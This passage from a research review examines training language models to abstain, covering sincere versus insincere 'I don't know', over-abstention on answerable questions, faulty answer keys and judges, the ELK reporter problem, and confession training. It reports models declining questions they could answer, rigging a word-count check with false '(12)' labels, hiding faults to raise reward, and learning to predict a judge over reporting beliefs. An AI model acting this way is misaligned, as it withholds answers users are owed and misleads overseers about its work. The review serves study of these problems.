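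Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's response described its choice of "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention and that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. But a third option on a true/false question also suggests that some questions have no settled answer, which may be why the models abstained. Their answers did depend on the content, since they chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of problems that the facts left open.

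The researchers then removed the option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model either knows an answer or flips a coin, and *α* is the share it knows, then

*α* + (1 − *α*)/2 = 0.66

which gives *α* = 0.32. On that assumption, the models knew the answer in about a third of these cases. But a model that was 66% confident in every answer would produce the same result, and with a threshold of 75% it would be right to abstain every time. The accuracy alone can't show that the abstentions were insincere.

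A model can be cautious enough to decline many questions it would have got right without being insincere. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the multiple-choice questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain and the prompt urged caution, it abstained on 56.6% and got 30.0% of the full set right, so it gave up right answers on roughly 60% of the questions it declined. Yet its abstentions followed its confidence, and it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

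Ling and colleagues also asked the models why they had abstained. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models attributed this to the problem being unanswerable, not to their own inability to solve it. "Unknown" in this experiment is therefore a false claim about the problem. If the models believed it, they were sincere but mistaken, the reverse of the model that says it doesn't know where the poet was born.

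Ling and colleagues looked for where the abstention arises in Olmo-3-7B, a smaller open model, by converting the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word. Adding the option raised the probability of "Unknown" sharply only in the last eight of 33 layers, and the rise was largest in the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. They interpret this as the middle layers keeping the right answer while the later layers override it. However, they didn't read "true" or "false" from the middle layers. They inferred that the right answer was there from the late rise and from the models' success without the option. The commercial models' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, since it supported the right answer in 40.6% of abstentions and the wrong one in 37.4%.

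Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, may explain why models sometimes abstain without first being uncertain. They compared how activations change when a model declines for lack of knowledge and when it declines a harmful request. The two changes pointed in similar directions, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 (1 means the same direction), and differed more in the later layers. They suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. If so, some training that makes a model more willing to refuse could make it say "I don't know" more often without making it less sure. But uncertainty can drive abstention too. When Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's activations to raise or lower its confidence, its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%.

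### Opposite labels for similar questions

Abstention training can teach a model to decline questions it can answer. Suppose a model is asked about two poets and gives slightly more probability to the right town for one and to a wrong town for the other. Its internal states for the two questions may be almost identical, but training on correctness labels teaches it to answer the first and decline the second.

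Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this a static conflict. They used the model's activations to match each question labelled "I don't know" with the most similar question labelled with an answer, and counted a conflict if the cosine similarity was above a threshold such as 0.97. Labelling by correctness alone produced many conflicts because a tiny change in activations can switch the model's top choice from right to wrong. Certainty changes more smoothly, so also using it to select questions reduced the conflicts.

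Labels can also go out of date, which is called a dynamic conflict. After brief training on questions the model already answered well, its accuracy improved on up to 69% of the MMLU questions it had mostly got wrong, and on 12% to 23% of such questions in TriviaQA. The original labels would still train the model to decline the questions it had improved on.

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT (short for "certainty represented knowledge flow") to reduce over-abstention. It drops questions labelled "I don't know" if the model's accuracy on them is rising. From the rest, it keeps the questions with the least certain answers, and from the questions the model gets right, it keeps those with the most certain answers. This selection also tends to remove confident errors from the training data, and their labels are the ones most likely to teach an insincere "I don't know".

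These are the shares of right and wrong answers for Llama 3 8B, in percent, with the remainder mostly declined:

| Test questions | Before training | Correctness labels | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 right, 33.1 wrong | 63.9 right, 21.6 wrong | 53.3 right, 9.6 wrong |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 right, 33.2 wrong | 45.4 right, 13.2 wrong | 43.5 right, 10.9 wrong |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 right, 59.7 wrong | 17.2 right, 25.6 wrong | 19.0 right, 27.5 wrong |

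CRaFT scored better than correctness labels on the researchers' combined measure. For this model on MMLU and TriviaQA, that measure subtracts about two right answers for each wrong one. But CRaFT gave fewer right answers in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four question sets. It improved the trade-off between right and wrong answers more than it reduced over-abstention.

The mix of training examples may explain part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every answer, even though Llama 3 8B originally got about two TriviaQA questions right for each one wrong. If they drew the examples for the correctness version at random, each "I don't know" example counted about eight times as much as in the natural mix. With *λ* = 8, the earlier formula for weighted examples gives a threshold of 8/9, or 89%, instead of 50%.

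Later methods try to limit the spillover in other ways. *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each "I don't know" example will change the model's parameters, and gives more weight to examples that should increase abstention on questions the model gets wrong without also increasing it on those it gets right. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) scores each question by the model's expected accuracy instead of sorting questions into known and unknown.

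An and colleagues got better results by training only on the questions their probe classified most clearly as known or unknown. Qwen3 8B scored 77.6 out of 100 for reliability on TriviaQA when they trained it on the clearest quarter of the questions, and 73.2 when they trained it on the quarter nearest the probe's boundary between known and unknown. Changing the share of "I don't know" examples made right and wrong answers rise or fall together, and An and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can't eliminate both over-abstention and hallucination.

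### Testing whether an abstention is sincere

Existing tests mostly check whether a model declines the right questions. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask a model a set of questions, then repeat the ones it refused and require an answer. They use the results to estimate the rank correlation between the model's probability of refusing and its probability of error. A model that declined every question it would have confidently answered wrong would do well on this test, even if all those refusals were insincere.

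A test of sincerity would compare refusals with confidence instead:

1. Ask the trained model each question without an option to decline. Record its answer and several measures of its confidence.
2. Ask the same questions with permission to decline, using several prompts, in case one of them triggers abstention by itself.
3. Find the confidence at which the model declines half the time, and treat this as its threshold.
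4. Look at the questions it declines despite confidence well above that threshold, and compare how often it declines right and wrong answers held with equal confidence.

If the model's abstentions are sincere, they should become rarer as its confidence rises, and at a given level of confidence it should withhold right and wrong answers about equally often. If it withholds many right and wrong answers alike when its confidence is well above the threshold for answering, the prompt or the training data may be the cause. If it withholds mainly wrong answers, it has learned a sign of error that the confidence measures don't capture. The developer could then ask the model how likely the withheld answer is to be right. A low estimate would suggest that the model doubts the answer, while a high one would suggest that it is saying "I don't know" about something it still believes.

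Kumaran and colleagues carried out much of this procedure, but on models without special abstention training. To compare the two targets, a developer would have to train a copy of the same model on each target and then measure each copy's confidence again, because the original measurements would be out of date.

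## Questions whose answer key is wrong or missing

A correctness label records whether an answer matched a key or satisfied a judge, which usually, but not always, corresponds to whether the answer was true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that the makers of question sets specify whether their labels measure truth or agreement with a key or judge. Raters can all agree that an answer differs from the reference without establishing that it is false.

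### A right answer marked wrong

Suppose a poet was born in Marseille, but a popular encyclopedia lists Lyon and the writer of the answer key copied it. The model answers "Marseille" in nine of ten samples and "Lyon" in one. The belief target trains it to answer "Marseille". R-Tuning-R counts "Marseille" as an error and so trains the model to say "I don't know", which is false and insincere because the model does know. The main version of R-Tuning trains it to write "Lyon" and add "I am unsure".

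Reinforcement learning can do more damage. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If the key wrongly lists Lyon, and six of eight replies name Marseille, one names Lyon and one abstains, the average reward is (1 − 6)/8 = −0.625. "Lyon" is 1.625 above the average, the abstention is 0.625 above it, and "Marseille" is 0.375 below it, so training pushes the model most strongly towards the wrong town. If no reply names Lyon, only the abstention is above average, and the model learns to abstain.

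A few scattered mistakes in the key matter less. In the hundred-question example, suppose the key wrongly rejects three of the 50 confident right answers. The apparent error rate on confident questions rises from 10 in 60 to 13 in 60, and the model would still be more likely to answer each of them than to decline. But if the encyclopedia gave wrong birthplaces for a whole group of poets, most of the labels for that group would be "I don't know", and the model would learn to decline questions about all of them. And if the model had learned the encyclopedia's mistake, the key would mark "Lyon" as right, so both targets would train the model to keep repeating it.

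### How often answer keys are wrong

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. One of them describes a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The original answer key listed the reticular formation as the site of the damage, but the correct answer is the midbrain, so a model that answered correctly was marked wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check the whole exam. They kept 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Some revisions only repaired the worked solution, so the share of wrong keys can't be calculated from these figures. Models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items where the experts changed the question or the answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100,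 so much of its apparent overconfidence on these questions came from faults in the exam. Human experts made the final decisions, but models had proposed some of the repairs, which may have biased the new answers towards the ones models give. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) separately checked 99 physics questions from HLE and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

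Mistakes in an answer key tend to cluster among the questions that models get wrong. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested models on 3,076 medical exam questions, then had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 of the keys without seeing the models' answers. A second reviewer was told to defend the key against each objection. Twelve models had all missed 107 of the questions, and the objection held up for 65 of these. The reviewers judged 18 of the 65 keys wrong and one outdated, and they judged the remaining questions ambiguous or found another answer equally defensible. The audit found no faults in 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly. No clinician has checked these verdicts, and the auditor may share some mistakes with the models it was indirectly defending. Still, the questions every model misses are the ones that the correctness target labels "I don't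 know", so a key that is wrong on a few percent of all questions can be wrong on a much larger share of the questions with that label.

SimpleQA shows a similar problem. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or the sources didn't support a single answer. The rate for the full set is probably lower, since the researchers had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong. The worst figures come from *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about patients' hospital records. An emergency physician reviewed 241 records from an audit of its answers and rated the reference answer outright wrong in 29.5% of them and fully correct in 44%.

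However, when a confident model disagrees with the key, the model is often wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked at cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. Another model checked these questions against authoritative sources and confirmed a mistake in the key in only 23.8% of them. In some of the rest, the key and the models were both wrong or the checker couldn't decide.

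### Errors made by judges

Even with a correct key, the model's answer still has to be compared with it. Asaria and colleagues matched the text against a list of accepted names, which misses correct answers in unexpected wording. Using a model as a judge works better for such answers. One expert reviewed 50 verdicts from Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge and fully agreed with 49. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports a judge that was right about 92% of the time on short answers, also in a small sample.

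The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. On legal questions, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that the raters accepted, and in only 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. It was especially likely to reject answers that were correct but not specific enough. The raters accepted 72% of the answers, so the judge rejected 15% of the correct ones. R-Tuning-R would have replaced every answer the judge marked wrong with "I don't know", although 28% of those answers were right.

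A harsh judge is even more of a problem when the developer sets a high penalty. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, but the judge rejects 15% of its answers in a way the model can't predict. With a penalty of 9, the model earns on average

0.85 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.5

points per answer, so the best policy is to decline every question. This happens with any penalty above 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. TruthRL's near-total abstention under a crude marking rule may have been an extreme case. In practice, a model could avoid some of the rejections by learning to write more specific answers.

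Other judges are too lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60–65% of the mistakes made by the best small models it tested as judges were wrong answers accepted as correct. Training with such a judge would teach a model to guess more. Using several judges doesn't always help, because averaging can't remove an error that they all share (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026). For example, judges that see only the reference answer will all tend to mark down correct answers that the reference omits.

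Abstention training also needs a grader that recognises abstentions. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's automatic grader mark the same responses ten times and examined those whose grades varied most. Some were partial refusals, such as a reply that a television series never gives the exact number of years a character has worked in his department. The grader was inconsistent about whether these counted as attempts to answer. Under TruthRL's rewards, such a reply gets 0 if it is graded as an abstention and −1 if it is graded as a wrong answer.

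### Predicting the judge instead of reporting a belief

A model trained on a judge's verdicts might learn to report what it knows or to predict what the judge will accept. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for AI systems that know more than their human supervisors.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, works out what will happen in the vault and what the camera will show. The developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple situations, in which people can watch the footage and be sure of the answer. This training could produce either of two reporters:

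- A direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the vault and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers in every simple situation, so they have the same training loss. But if a thief steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. Nothing in the labels favours the translator, and if the people labelling the footage ever make a mistake, the simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

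Answer keys create the same ambiguity. A model that reports its beliefs and one that predicts the key give the same answer when the key is right and the model knows the answer. But the key wrongly lists Lyon as the birthplace of the poet born in Marseille, so the model that predicts the key says "Lyon" and gets the higher reward. Asking for a confidence figure doesn't remove the ambiguity. Under the Brier score, a model would do best to report the probability that the judge approves. With the legal judge above, a model that was always right would learn to report 85%.

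Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to handle imperfect labels. A developer could penalise an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, train a second AI to point out how that person might be mistaken, or recheck the few examples that have an unusually large influence on what the model learns. They note that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would clearly be tolerable. Every error rate in the previous two sections is far higher, although training might still work with error rates above 1 in 10,000.

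Even with perfect labels, the translator and the simulator would have the same loss. The developer would need some other way to make training produce the translator, and the proposals so far have counterexamples. One proposal rewards reporters whose answers are harder to predict, on the assumption that a translator draws on more detail. *ELK prize results*, a later review of proposed solutions, gives a counterexample in which a simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage. These arguments concern the worst case and don't show that training usually produces a simulator.

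The problem grows as models take on questions that people can't answer. In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues' experts, most of them researchers with master's degrees or doctorates, could not settle 689 questions in HLE, even though each came with a reference answer. A problem that nobody has solved has no reference answer. Correctness labels are still possible for formal proofs and programs, because a computer can check the proof or run the program. For a new explanation of a disease or a historical event, a label may record only whether the explanation convinced the judge. The belief target doesn't require correctness labels for either kind of question.

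### Beliefs that nobody checks

This independence also means that the belief target can't be used to detect when a firm belief is false. Lower confidence is some evidence that a question is badly written, since models' stated confidence rose by 2 to 11 points when Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question statements. This can help identify ambiguous questions, but not clear questions to which the model has learned a false answer.

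Even a flawed key can catch many of these errors. How far to trust it depends on how often the model is wrong. Let *e* be the model's true error rate and *k* the share of questions on which the key is wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated and a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key, the key marks a share *e* + (1 − *e*)*k* of the answers as wrong, and (1 − *e*)*k* of that is really right. With a key that is wrong on 3% of questions:

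| Model's true error rate | Answers marked wrong | Share of those that are really right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.1% | 7% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 21% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 49% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 75% |

For the weakest of these models, nearly all the answers marked wrong really are wrong, and a developer who ignored the key would leave many false beliefs uncorrected. For the strongest, three quarters of the "I don't know" labels would go to questions it had answered correctly. When a strong model confidently gives an answer that differs from the key, the developer would do better to look up the answer and correct whichever is wrong. This takes much less work than rechecking every question, but it misses errors that the model and the key share.

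### Rewarding honesty separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (3 December 2025) describes a way to train honesty without an answer key. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, a separate report on that answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and objectives the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

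A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. If a model cheats on a task and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission. Ordinary training combines correctness, helpfulness, style and honesty in one reward, so a model can increase its reward by hiding a fault.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke it into cheating, breaking instructions, hallucinating and scheming. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage counts all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the model failed to confess to more than 4.4% of its violations. Most of the missed confessions happened because the model was confused by ambiguous instructions or hadn't noticed its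 mistake.

The judge assesses whether the evidence in the confession supports the model's account, without a list of which answers broke the rules. In a follow-up post, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model does better by being honest with such a judge because telling the truth is easier than constructing a convincing lie. A model that rigged a programming test can show how it did so, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for faults. Even if the judge would believe a false denial half the time, the model does better to confess as long as the judge would accept an honest confession more often than that.

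In one experiment, the judge was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these violations in the main answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

If this method were applied to abstention, a model could guess in its main answer and then report that it had guessed. The developer would still have to show users the report or use it to withhold the guess. The method would not help when the model has a false belief, such as that the poet was born in Lyon, because the model would have no guess to report. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer honestly about the faults it is asked about but omit others that nobody thought to ask about.

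A commenter on Barak and colleagues' post objected that the reporter problem returns in the cases that matter most. When faults are hard for people to notice, the model may learn to confess only those a person would have found, and checking its claim that nothing else is wrong is as hard as checking the original answer. By Barak and colleagues' reasoning, the model would then gain nothing by being honest, because the judge would almost always believe its denial.

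Another commenter replied that language models learn well despite careless labels, perhaps because later training mostly strengthens tendencies they already have, which may include a tendency to report honestly. A third accepted this for random mistakes but not for consistent ones. A model can't learn to predict which right answers tired raters will reject at random, but if the raters all consult the same encyclopedia, predicting its mistakes earns a reward every time.
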